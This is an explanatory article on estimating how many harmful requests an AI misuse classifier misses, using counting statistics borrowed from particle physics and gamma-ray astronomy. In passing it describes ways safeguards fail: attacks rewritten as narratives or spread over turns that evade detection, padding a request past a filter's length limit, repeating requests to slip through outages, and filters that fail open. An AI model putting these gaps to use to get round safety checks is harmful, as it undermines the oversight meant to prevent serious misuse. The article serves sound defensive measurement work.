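# Estimating what a misuse classifier misses from counts in benign traffic

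## Flags, misses and the traffic used for calibration

A misuse classifier is a program that scores requests to an AI model, or conversations with it, and flags those it classifies as harmful. AI companies run them to keep people from using their models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harm. Every classifier misses some harmful requests, and companies want to know what share. This is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all the harmful requests in ordinary traffic.

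One proposal borrows a method from particle physics. Physicists measure how often a detector responds in a set of events they understand well, as a ratio of two counts, and apply that ratio to the events they want to study. Similarly, an AI company could try calibrating its classifier on traffic it believes to be benign and using the result to estimate what the classifier misses elsewhere. However, benign traffic contains no harmful requests for the classifier to miss.

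### Scores, thresholds and flags

Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers used with its Claude Fable 5 model as smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests and outputs during an interaction. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they run on every user request and also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. When they flag something, the system usually passes the request to a less capable model.

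Behind each flag is a number. The classifier gives the request a score, and the company chooses a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule for Google's models in a form that fits most classifiers:

flag = 1 if score > τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ is the threshold. Some classifiers produce one score for a whole prompt. The one that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built for the company Reflection AI produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and raises a flag at the first token above the threshold.

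A lower threshold produces more flags, both correct and mistaken. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, and calls this a "safety margin". Researchers at Anthropic have also chosen thresholds by starting from the number of mistaken flags the developer can tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, chose thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Alfano and colleagues allowed flags on at most 5% of a set of benign conversations. Choosing a threshold this way fixes how often the classifier disturbs benign users in the calibration data, but not the share of harmful requests it catches, which has to be measured separately.

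### The four outcomes

Suppose a company receives a million requests in a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,798 | 997,202 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates describe this table:

- The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 800 / 1,000 = 80%. Physicists call it efficiency and machine-learning papers call it recall.
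- The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it does not flag, here 20%. It is always one minus the detection rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests that it flags, here 1,998 / 999,000 = 0.2%.
- Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 0.1%.

A reviewer who works through the 2,798 flags will find that only 800, or 29%, are correct. This share is the classifier's precision, and it depends heavily on prevalence. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.8%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, points out that precision on a balanced test set gives little idea of how many wrong flags a moderator will face when harm is rare.

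The relation is simple to write down. With π for prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) applied this formula to detectors of AI agents that an attacker has redirected with planted instructions. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

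The table also depends on sorting requests into harmful and benign. Companies draw that line in different places, so a detection rate means little unless its author says which definition applies. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a false positive is a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, and the scope includes virology and toxicology questions that could serve good or bad ends. A flag on a vaccine researcher's virology question is therefore correct by that definition, though it would be a false alarm if judged by the researcher's intent.

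### Why misses are hard to count

False alarms are found in the course of ordinary work, because reviewers can read them among the flagged requests and users whose requests failed have a reason to complain. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. Users who get help with an attack don't report that the classifier missed it.

The invented example has 200 misses among 997,202 unflagged requests. A reviewer reading unflagged requests at random would have to read nearly 5,000 on average to find each miss, and would have to recognise it on sight.

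According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' exchanges with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. The company later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message that people had sent in those exchanges. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which people try to obtain harmful output in order to test a safeguard. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence about the transcripts they read, but it doesn't show how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, because staff read only transcripts it had flagged.

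The same imbalance affects what a company can report when it changes a classifier. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, it put the reduction in switches to the less capable model on biology queries at about 85%. It gave no figure for harmful and dual-use research content, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on it.

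Reading every flag with perfect judgement would not solve the problem, as a little algebra makes clear. The share of all requests that the classifier flags is

flag rate = πD + (1 − π)F

Reviewing the flags separates the two terms and gives the company πD, the correct flags as a share of all traffic, which is 0.08% in the example. But πD is the product of prevalence and the detection rate, and review does not give either one separately. A prevalence of 0.1% with a detection rate of 80% gives 0.08%, and so does a prevalence of 0.4% with a detection rate of 20%. In the second case, the week contains 4,000 harmful requests, of which the classifier flags 800 and misses 3,200. Reviewers would find 800 correct flags and about 1,992 false alarms, compared with 800 and 1,998 in the first case. They could not tell from the flags whether the classifier had missed 200 harmful requests or 3,200.

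### How far a count can be trusted

Six false alarms more or fewer would not help them either, because counts vary by more than that from week to week. When a count is the result of many independent chances, each of them improbable, it follows the Poisson distribution. If its mean is λ, the probability of observing exactly k is

P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a count strays from its mean, is the square root of λ. In the example each of 999,000 benign requests has a 0.2% chance of a flag. The mean is 1,998 and the standard deviation about 45, so roughly 95 weeks in 100 would bring between 1,909 and 2,087 false alarms with no change in the classifier or its users. Large counts are steadier in proportion. The standard deviation is about 2% of the mean here, but it is 50% when the mean is four. A confidence interval, a range of values compatible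 with the data, expresses this uncertainty for a rate.

The Poisson formula assumes that false alarms occur independently, but they often do not. One programmer testing a security tool may send 200 nearly identical requests, and the classifier will probably flag all of them or none. Suppose all the false alarms in the example arrived in batches of 200. A typical week would then contain about ten batches, and the standard deviation would be the square root of 200 × 1,998, or about 632. That is about fourteen times the Poisson figure, so an interval that ignored the clustering would be too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which deals with the same problem in tests of language models, recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters. If all the results in a cluster agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

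*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) shows how uneven real traffic can be. It collected about a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models. One jailbreak prompt, a text written to trick the model into breaking its rules, appeared 3,903 times and came from 211 users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 34% of the English conversations involved a request for fiction. Of the users who requested fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Keeping only one conversation per user reduced the share of fiction from 34% to 7.1%. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a later and larger release of the data and removed 3,099 network addresses that were unusually busy or looked shared. This removed 677,000 conversations, an average of 218 per address.

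The flag rate per conversation can differ considerably from the flag rate per user, because a few heavy users can change the per-conversation rate a lot. An analyst should at least know how many different people produced a count before using its square root to estimate its uncertainty.

### From the control sample to the target

The analyst calibrates the classifier on a reference window, a stretch of traffic the analyst assumes is benign, and applies the resulting rate to the traffic in a target window. A control sample is any set of cases used to measure a detector's rate for use elsewhere. Examples include reference windows and collections of attacks written by hired testers.

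Traffic that an analyst takes to be benign may still contain harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detection tools over WildChat, and 10.46% of user turns were flagged by at least one. According to one of the tools, most of this was sexual material, which matters little when calibrating a weapons classifier but a great deal when calibrating one for sexual content. Even a little contamination can distort the result. At the rates in the invented example, one harmful request per thousand in the reference window raises its flag rate from 0.2% to 0.28%, and an analyst who believed the window was clean would overstate the false-alarm rate by two fifths.

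To get from the control sample to the target, the analyst needs a transfer assumption: the claim that a rate measured in the control sample also holds in the target. For the detection rate it reads

P(flag | harmful, target) = P(flag | control)

The left side is the probability the company wants to know: that the classifier flags a request, given that the request is harmful and belongs to the target window. The right side is what the company has measured. The equation can fail if the control sample contains the wrong class of request, or the right class in a different mix.

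A benign reference window contains no misuse, so it measures the false-alarm rate, P(flag | benign, reference), rather than the detection rate. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 0.2% and the detection rate is 80%. The difference is easier to overlook in a summary figure than when the two rates are written out. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages that ran at a company for 37 days. It raised 46 false alerts, about 1.24 a day. No attack occurred, and the paper notes that the detection rate could not be computed. It also reports an accuracy of 97.12%. With no attacks present, that figure is the share of harmless packages that passed, and a detector that never raised an alert would have scored 100%.

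The study's threshold came from another dataset, on which the detector caught 90% of malicious packages and flagged 10% of benign ones. At the company, it flagged only about 2.9% of benign packages. The detection rate may have changed too, but the 46 alerts cannot show whether it did without a further assumption, such as that the change of setting shifted the scores of malicious and benign packages by the same amount. Checking that assumption would require malicious packages.

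A control sample made up of harmful requests avoids this problem and can still mislead, because a classifier does not have one detection rate for everything harmful. Kramár and colleagues tested a single classifier at a single threshold on several kinds of cyberattack prompt:

| Kind of harmful prompt | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Short attack with a known jailbreak applied | 2.4% |
| Attack inside a very long prompt | 3.0% |
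| Short, direct attack | 8.6% |
| Attack that builds up over several turns | 26.3% |
| Attack that another model has rewritten as a narrative | 42.5% |

The overall detection rate is an average over kinds of request,

P(flag | harmful) = Σ (share of kind t) × (detection rate for kind t)

and the shares belong to the traffic, not to the classifier. Take a control sample with 90% short, direct attacks and 10% known jailbreaks. Its miss rate is 8.0%. If the target window is half direct attacks and half narratives, the miss rate there is 25.5%, with the same classifier and the same threshold. A larger control sample would narrow the confidence interval around 8.0% and bring it no closer to 25.5%.

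False-alarm rates also depend on the mix of traffic. The same classifier flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. To calculate precision at different attack rates, Abbasi and colleagues assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. But when they varied the share of benign sessions that resemble attacks, precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

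An analyst who knows how the two mixes differ can correct for the difference by reweighting the control cases so that their mix matches the target's. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of request in the target must also occur in the control sample, because reweighting cannot account for a kind that nobody has measured. Overlap is hard to secure for misuse because attackers can see which of their requests fail and reword them, and the harmful requests in the target window therefore tend to drift towards the kinds that the classifier misses.

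## The background-only window in particle physics: an efficiency as a ratio of two counts

Particle physicists often search for a rare process among many ordinary events that look like it. They call the events they want signal and the others background. To separate the two, they apply cuts, which are rules for discarding events. Good cuts remove most of the background and keep most of the signal, but some background gets through, and physicists need to know how much.

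Ranucci (2009), in *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals*, describes a common way to measure it. The physicist is looking for signal in one range of energies, the observation window. Next to it lies a window of the same width where the physicist expects only background. The physicist applies the cuts there and counts. If the neighbouring window holds n events and k of them survive the cuts, the estimated surviving fraction is

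p = k / n

If two of ten events survive the cuts, p is 20%. Using that figure in the observation window assumes that background survives the cuts equally often in both windows. This is plausible when the windows are close in energy, but it can fail if the mix of background processes differs between them.

### From two counts to one fraction

Both counts would come out differently if the physicist ran the experiment again. The total n follows a Poisson distribution with some mean μ, and each event survives the cuts with probability p, independently of the others. The number of survivors k is therefore Poisson with mean pμ, the number of removed events r = n − k is Poisson with mean (1 − p)μ, and k and r are independent. Someone who knows only that eight events failed the cuts has learned nothing about how many survived, because the total is random. If they also knew that the total was ten,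 they could conclude that exactly two survived.

Write a for the mean number of survivors and b for the mean number of removed events. The probability of observing both counts is the product

P(k, r) = (e^(−a) a^k / k!) × (e^(−b) b^r / r!)

and the probability of the total is

P(n) = e^(−(a+b)) (a + b)^n / n!

Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of k survivors when the total is n:

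P(k | n) = [n! / (k! r!)] × (a / (a + b))^k × (b / (a + b))^r

Since a / (a + b) = p, this is the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a coin with probability p of heads. It does not depend on the expected total μ. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) traces tests that use this result back to 1940. Statisticians call the observed total n an ancillary statistic. *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (Cousins and Wasserman, 2024) explains that n carries information about how uncertain the ratio is but not about the ratio itself, so most statisticians treat it as fixed.

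The ratio of the two Poisson means is

a / b = p / (1 − p)

The physicist can therefore convert an interval for p into an interval for the ratio by applying this formula to each endpoint. With two survivors in ten events, the estimated ratio is 0.25, and a 95% interval for p of 2.5% to 55.6% gives an interval for the ratio of about 0.026 to 1.25.

Because k is part of n, k and n are not independent, although k and r are. Ranucci works out the covariance between k and n and finds that the variance of k/n is p(1 − p)/μ, the binomial result. Leaving out the covariance gives p(1 + p)/μ instead. This mistake hardly matters when p is tiny, but it makes the standard error about 63 times too large when p is 99.95%.

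### Intervals for a small sample

Physicists usually quote the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It consists of the values of p under which the observed count would not be too surprising. For a 95% interval, the two ends satisfy

P(k or more survivors | n, p_low) = 0.025

P(k or fewer survivors | n, p_up) = 0.025

For two survivors in ten, this gives the 2.5% and 55.6% used above.

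The coverage of an interval is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval never covers less than 95% of the time, but it often covers more, because counts are whole numbers and the probability in each tail can rarely equal exactly 2.5%. With ten events and a true p of 5%, the intervals for zero, one and two survivors all contain 5%, while the interval for three survivors starts at 6.7%. The coverage is therefore the chance of two survivors or fewer, which is 98.8%, and the interval is wider than it needs to be. By a formula that Cousins and colleagues cite, coverage is at least 97.5% for every value of p when the total is five or less. Physicists and statisticians call such intervals "exact" because they use the binomial probabilities directly, not because their coverage is exactly 95%.

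Feldman and Cousins popularised an alternative in particle physics in 1998. For each candidate value of p, the physicist ranks the possible counts by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the count under that p divided by its probability under k/n, the p that fits it best. The physicist accepts counts from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to at least 95%. The interval contains every p for which the observed count is accepted. The two tails no longer need to stay below 2.5% each, so the accepted total exceeds 95% by less. With no survivors among ten events, the upper limit is 26.7% by this method and 30.8% by Clopper–Pearson. In Ranucci's comparison for ten events at a confidence level of 68.27%, the likelihood-ratio intervals were shorter for every outcome except three and seven survivors, and they always covered the true p at least 68.27% of the time.

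Many people use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which for 95% confidence is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For two survivors in ten, the Wald interval runs from −4.8% to 44.8%, and for zero in ten its width is zero. Cousins and colleagues rank it among the worst of the popular methods. For quick estimates they suggest the Wilson score interval, which dates from 1927 and gives 5.7% to 51.0% for two in ten. *Position* (2025) also argues against the Wald interval for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

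Ranucci adds a method for physicists who know the expected total, μ, in advance. It ranks all pairs of n and k together, rather than ranking the values of k separately for each n. Coverage that is too high at one total can then offset coverage that is too low at another. With μ = 10, the intervals become substantially shorter, and their coverage comes close to the stated 68.27%. The method can also return an empty interval, as it did for totals of 14 or more when all or none of the events survived. Ranucci suggests quoting a 95% interval in such cases. If μ is unknown, physicists can use the observed n instead, which causes slight under-coverage.

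Cousins and colleagues prefer "mid-P" intervals, which do not need μ and include only half the probability of the observed count in each tail. Coverage is then sometimes too low for a particular total, but it is good on average when the total fluctuates. All these refinements matter most when there are only a handful of events. AI companies count hundreds or thousands of flags, and at that size the methods nearly agree.

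### A hundred flags in 200,000 benign requests

The same arithmetic works for a classifier. Suppose a reference window holds 200,000 requests, all benign, and the classifier flags 100 of them. The flagged fraction is 0.05%, and the 95% intervals are:

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.041% | 0.061% |
| Wilson | 0.041% | 0.061% |
| Wald | 0.040% | 0.060% |

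The ratio of flagged to unflagged requests is 100 / 199,900, which differs from 0.05% only in the fourth digit. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the count of 100 flags, which has a standard deviation of about 10, or 10%. That would also be true if the classifier had flagged 100 of two million requests. The uncertainty would be larger if the flags were clustered by user.

A false-alarm rate is worth knowing to this precision because small errors in it create a lot of work. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which deals with thresholds for classifiers built on language models, gives the example of an email filter with a 1% false-alarm rate that sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts receive 750.

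Sometimes the classifier flags nothing in the whole window. The estimate is then zero, which nobody should take literally, but an upper limit is easy to derive. If the true rate is p, the probability of no flags in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

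p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. With no flags in 200,000 benign requests, the false-alarm rate is below 0.0015% at 95% confidence. This bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is higher, at about 3.7/n, because it leaves only 2.5% in that tail. The rule is common in drug safety, where a drug may cause a side effect that no patient in its trials had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule gives an upper limit on the risk of such a side effect.

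The rule also gives the sample size needed to see a rare event. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once, a tester needs about three million trials. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this difficulty for harmful outputs. When testing found none, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit was zero, which is uninformative because no rate can be below zero.

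### The wrong class of event

Physicists use these cuts to remove background, and they measure the cuts in Ranucci's control window, which contains background. A misuse classifier should catch harmful requests, so its counterpart to that window would contain only harmful requests. This is easy to get backwards because "background" suggests the large, ordinary mass of events, which in AI traffic is benign.

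| In the physics experiment | For the misuse classifier |
|---|---|
| Background, which the cuts should remove | Harmful requests, which the classifier should flag |
| Signal, which the cuts should keep | Benign requests, which the classifier should pass |
| Background that survives the cuts | Misses |
| Signal that the cuts remove | False alarms |
| Window with only background | Window with only harmful requests |

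Ranucci's p is therefore a miss rate. An analyst with a benign window measures a false-positive rate, whose counterpart in physics is the share of signal that the cuts wrongly discard. Physicists need that share too, but a background-only window contains no signal, so they cannot measure it there, just as the analyst cannot measure a miss rate in a benign window.

Suppose the analyst overlooks this and applies Ranucci's formula to the benign window. Of 200,000 requests, 199,900 passed, so the surviving fraction is 99.95%. The analyst would then estimate that the classifier misses 99.95% of harmful requests (95% interval 99.939% to 99.959%) and catches one in 2,000.

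That is absurd for a classifier that discriminates at all. It amounts to saying that the detection rate D equals the false-alarm rate F, and when D = F the formula for precision reduces to

precision = πF / (πF + (1 − π)F) = π

The proportion of misuse among the flags would be no higher than in the traffic as a whole. A reviewer who finds that 29% of flags are correct, when far fewer than 29% of requests are harmful, already knows that this is false.

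The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it is an interval for the pass rate of benign requests. The miss rate depends on how many harmful requests the classifier missed and how many it flagged, and both counts are zero in a benign window. Cousins and colleagues discuss this case. An experimenter who observes no events of either kind has learned nothing about the ratio of their means, and the only sensible interval for that ratio runs from zero to infinity. The corresponding interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to 100%.

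If we assume that the classifier flags harmful requests at least as often as benign ones, its miss rate is at most 99.95%, which is correct but nearly useless. A set of 300 harmful requests, all flagged, would be far more informative about misses than 200,000 benign ones. By the rule of three, it would put the miss rate below 1% for harmful requests of that kind.

More sophisticated calibration on benign data does not get around the problem. *ConformalGuard* uses conformal prediction, which gives each new case a p-value that is small when the case looks unlike the benign calibration cases. If the classifier flags every case with a p-value of at most α, the method guarantees that

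P(p-value ≤ α | benign) ≤ α

The guarantee applies only to benign cases. It holds for any fixed scoring function, provided new benign cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a similar bound for a threshold set on m independent safe cases. If the analyst aims for a false-alarm rate of q, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

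q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

With 200,000 safe cases and δ = 5%, the added margin is 0.30 percentage points. The paper notes that "False-positive control alone does not bound" the share of unsafe cases the detector misses.

Counts from a benign window alone cannot show how many harmful requests a classifier misses. Two classifiers could use the same threshold and give each benign request the same score, while one scores all harmful requests just above the threshold and catches them, and the other scores them all just below it and misses them. Both would flag the same requests in any benign window, however long. Physicists also use background-only windows to subtract background from an excess of events, but that is a different calculation, which also needs counts from the observation window.

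### Requests that the classifier never scored

Some harmful requests go unflagged because the classifier never scored them. The service that runs it may have been down, or the request may have been longer than the classifier can read. If the system lets unscored requests through, every harmful one among them is a miss, even if the classifier would have flagged it. Benign requests go unscored for the same reasons, so an analyst can count how often this happens without having any harmful ones.

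This splits the miss rate into two parts:

P(unflagged | harmful) = P(unscored | harmful) + P(scored, but score ≤ τ | harmful)

With u for the share of harmful requests that the classifier never scores and v for the share of the scored ones that fall at or below the threshold, this is

miss rate = u + (1 − u)v

The analyst can estimate u from a benign window under a transfer assumption that is much weaker than the one in the previous calculation:

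P(unscored | harmful, target) = P(unscored | benign, reference)

Nothing in the benign window bears on v, because v depends on the scores of harmful requests.

Suppose that 600 of the 200,000 benign requests went through unscored, so that u is 0.3%. If tests on harmful requests show that v is 20%, the overall miss rate is 0.3% + 99.7% × 20%, or about 20.2%. Without such tests, the analyst knows from the benign window only that the miss rate is between 0.3% and the earlier ceiling of 99.95%.

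Even the 0.3% is less certain than it looks. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 600 in 200,000 is 0.28% to 0.33%, but it assumes the 600 requests are independent. If the window covers a week of steady traffic, a single half-hour outage would account for all of them, and one outage is poor evidence of how many to expect next week.

A company can make this estimate only if it records which requests its classifier did not score. According to Microsoft's documentation, when the content filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response then includes an error message marking it as unfiltered, so a developer can count these cases. If the system blocked the requests instead, an outage would inconvenience benign users but cause no misses.

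The transfer assumption is most plausible for outages like these, which affect whatever requests arrive at the time. Persistent attackers can still exploit them. If timeouts affect 0.3% of requests at random, someone who sends the same harmful request 100 times has a 26% chance that at least one copy goes through unscored. The miss rate per request is still 0.3%, so estimating how many attackers succeed requires a different calculation.

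Limits on length are less random. Google Cloud's documentation for Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses, gives a limit of 65,536 tokens for its jailbreak filter. When a text exceeds the limit and the filter finds no match, the service returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of reporting that it found nothing. A company can therefore count such requests separately, unless it logs both results as "unflagged". But anyone can look up the limit and pad a harmful request past it. If 0.3% of benign requests exceed the limit and 10% of harmful ones do, then u is 10%, and the benign window understates it by a factor of more than thirty.

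Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists other gaps that depend on where a request goes or what form it takes. The platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable, returns an error or does not operate in the region. The integration also does not support screening uploaded documents such as PDFs. A benign window of typed prompts from one region would not reveal the gaps that affect PDFs or other regions.

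Unscored traffic can be unevenly distributed, as it was when Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover contractor traffic. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges in those eleven months, all through the company's human-feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags. On those platforms u was 100%, and nobody could have detected this from a window of ordinary customer traffic. The contractors were also not a random sample of users. Outside vendors had hired them, and Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

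## On-source and off-source counting: what an excess of flags reveals

An analyst who counts flags in both a benign window and the target window can estimate how many of the target window's flags are correct without reading any of them. The analyst cannot tell from the benign count alone what the classifier misses. Gamma-ray astronomers use the same two-count calculation to find faint sources against a strong background.

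### Pointing a telescope on and off a source

Ground-based gamma-ray telescopes record the flashes of light that high-energy particles set off in the atmosphere. Most of the flashes come from cosmic rays, which are background. Selecting events by the shape of their images reduces this background by a factor of about 100, according to *Background Modelling in Very-High-Energy gamma-ray Astronomy* (Berge, Funk and Hinton, 2006). Even then, about half the events from the direction of a strong source such as the Crab nebula are background.

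Astronomers therefore measure the remaining background and subtract it. *Analysis Methods for Gamma-ray Astronomy* (2023) describes the method behind the first detection of the Crab nebula by a telescope of this type. The observer tracks the source for about 30 minutes, then an empty patch of sky for the same time under similar conditions.

Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, call this the on/off problem. Write n_on for the count with the telescope on the source and n_off for the count with it off the source. The exposure ratio is

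τ = expected background in the off count / expected background in the on count

In the simplest case τ is the ratio of the two observing times. (Earlier sections used τ for a classifier's threshold. In this section it always means the exposure ratio.) Dividing the off count by τ gives an estimate of the background in the on count, and what is left over is the excess:

excess = n_on − n_off / τ

*A Comparison of Limit Setting Methods for the On-Off Problem* (Rolke, 2015) gives this as the maximum-likelihood estimate, the signal that makes the two observed counts most probable. One real case that Cousins and colleagues list is a source near the star group Cygnus OB2. Astronomers counted 523 events on the source and 2,327 off it, with τ = 5.99. The estimated background was about 389 events, leaving an excess of 134.

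### The same subtraction for flags

Take the reference window from the previous section, with 100 flags in 200,000 requests, and suppose that the classifier flags 800 of 1,000,000 requests in the target window. All these numbers are invented. If the false-alarm rate is the same in both windows and nearly all the target requests are benign, then

τ = 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2

expected false alarms = 100 / 0.2 = 500

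excess = 800 − 500 = 300

About 300 of the 800 flags, or 37.5%, are therefore correct. Reviewers would arrive at the same quantity by reading all 800.

The two counts are independent, so their variances add. Dividing a count by τ divides its variance by τ², which gives

standard error = √(n_on + n_off / τ²) = √(800 + 2,500) ≈ 57

An approximate 95% interval for the excess is 187 to 413, and it would be wider if the flags are clustered by user. About three quarters of the variance comes from the reference window, because scaling up its 100 flags also scales up their random error. A reference window as long as the target window, with the same flag rate, would reduce the standard error to 36. An unlimited reference window would reduce it only to 28, the square root of the target window's 800 flags.

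Astronomers also test whether there is a source at all. If there is none, the 900 flags in the example are all false alarms, and each falls in the target window with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + τ) = 0.833

Given the total, the number in the target window then follows a binomial distribution, as the survivors did in Ranucci's calculation. Its mean is 750 and its standard deviation about 11. The p-value is the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed:

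p-value = P(n_on or more | n_on + n_off, ρ)

The p-value for 800 or more flags out of 900 is about 1.7 in a million. Physicists usually convert a p-value into the number of standard deviations that has the same tail probability in a normal distribution. Here that number is about 4.7. They commonly look for five standard deviations before claiming a discovery.

Dividing the excess by the square root of the estimated background can overstate the significance, because it treats the background as exactly known. In the example this gives 300 / √500, or 13.4 standard deviations. Cousins and colleagues include an artificial case with 200 events on the source, 10 off it and τ = 0.1, where this method gives 10 standard deviations and the binomial test gives 2.2. A company that calibrates on one day of traffic and applies the result to a month has much the same problem.

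### One equation with two unknowns

A real excess shows that the classifier caught something. Like a full review of the flags, though, it gives only the product of the amount of misuse and the detection rate. With H for the number of harmful requests in the target window and D for the detection rate,

expected excess = H × D

(Strictly it is H × (D − F), where F is the false-alarm rate, because each harmful request takes the place of a benign one that might have raised a false alarm. With F at 0.05% the difference is negligible.)

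An excess of 300 fits many combinations of the two unknowns:

| Miss rate | Harmful requests | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 333 | 300 | 33 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 |
| 99% | 30,000 | 300 | 29,700 |

Longer windows would pin down the 300 more precisely and leave all four rows standing.

Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. If the excess falls from 300 to 150, misuse may have halved, or attackers may have found a wording that halves the detection rate. The analyst would expect an excess of zero both from a window without misuse and from one full of misuse that the classifier never flags.

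### Dividing by a detection rate measured earlier

An analyst who already has a detection rate can solve for the rest:

harmful requests = excess / D

missed requests = excess × (1 − D) / D

With a detection rate of 80%, the excess of 300 implies 375 harmful requests, of which the classifier missed 75. The calculation takes the miss rate, here 20%, as an input, so any error in that rate carries through to the estimate. Kramár and colleagues found miss rates between 2.4% and 42.5% for one classifier, depending on the kind of attack. With the same excess of 300, miss rates in that range would mean between about 7 and about 222 missed requests.

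The security company Sophos made this kind of estimate for malicious software in 2020. Sophos' *How much malware is out there, anyway?* starts from the observation that a 90% catch rate does not give the number of files missed unless one also knows how common malware is. It explains the calculation with a medical example. Of 35,000 people tested for a disease, 2,029 test positive, and the test has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Sophos used simulation to find the infection rates that fit, but a formula gives the same central figure:

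prevalence = (share positive − F) / (D − F) = (5.80% − 3%) / (95% − 3%) ≈ 3.04%

For malware, Sophos also had to estimate D and F, which it did using labelled files from customers' computers. It estimated that in one week of May 2020, between 0.06% and 0.6% of files were malicious, and that its machine-learning model missed around 40,000 of them. Other parts of the product may have caught some of these. The interval for prevalence spans a factor of ten, even though it assumes that the labelled malware resembles the rest. That assumption is doubtful, because malware that has already been identified is probably easier to detect than malware nobody has noticed.

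Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, apply the same correction to jailbreaks. They model a population of users in which a small fraction are attackers and estimate how often a jailbreak succeeds. Their method first estimates the probability that a score exceeds a threshold, and then corrects it:

P(jailbreak) = P(score above threshold) × precision / detection rate

Multiplying the number of flags by precision removes the false alarms, as subtracting the background does in the on/off method. In the invented example, 800 flags × 37.5% precision / 80% detection rate gives the same 375 harmful requests. Wang and colleagues measure precision and the detection rate once, on labelled data, and state that the correction is exact only if both are the same in the population where it is applied.

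They also tested what happens when the assumption fails. They calibrated on attacks in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, then applied that calibration to attacks in a different style. When attackers made up one user in a thousand, the old calibration gave 0.58 times the correct probability. After they remeasured precision and the detection rate on the new attacks, the estimate was 1.03 times the correct value. The score and its threshold could still be used, but the correction had to be re-estimated from labelled examples of the new attacks.

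Even the 1.03 is less reassuring than it looks, because the score came from the internal states of Llama Guard, the same safety classifier that labelled which responses were jailbreaks. Any jailbreaks that Llama Guard failed to recognise would be missing from both the estimate and the figure used to check it.

Precision is especially hard to apply from one setting to another because it depends on prevalence. Wang and colleagues show that if one user in a thousand is an attacker and benign requests cross the threshold a thousandth as often as harmful ones, the estimate doubles.

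### Harmful requests in the reference window

The subtraction is accurate only if every flag in the reference window is a false alarm. If 40 of the 100 are correct, the remaining 60 give a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, so the target window should contain about 300 false alarms and 500 correct flags. An analyst who believes the reference window is clean would subtract 500 false alarms and report 300 correct flags.

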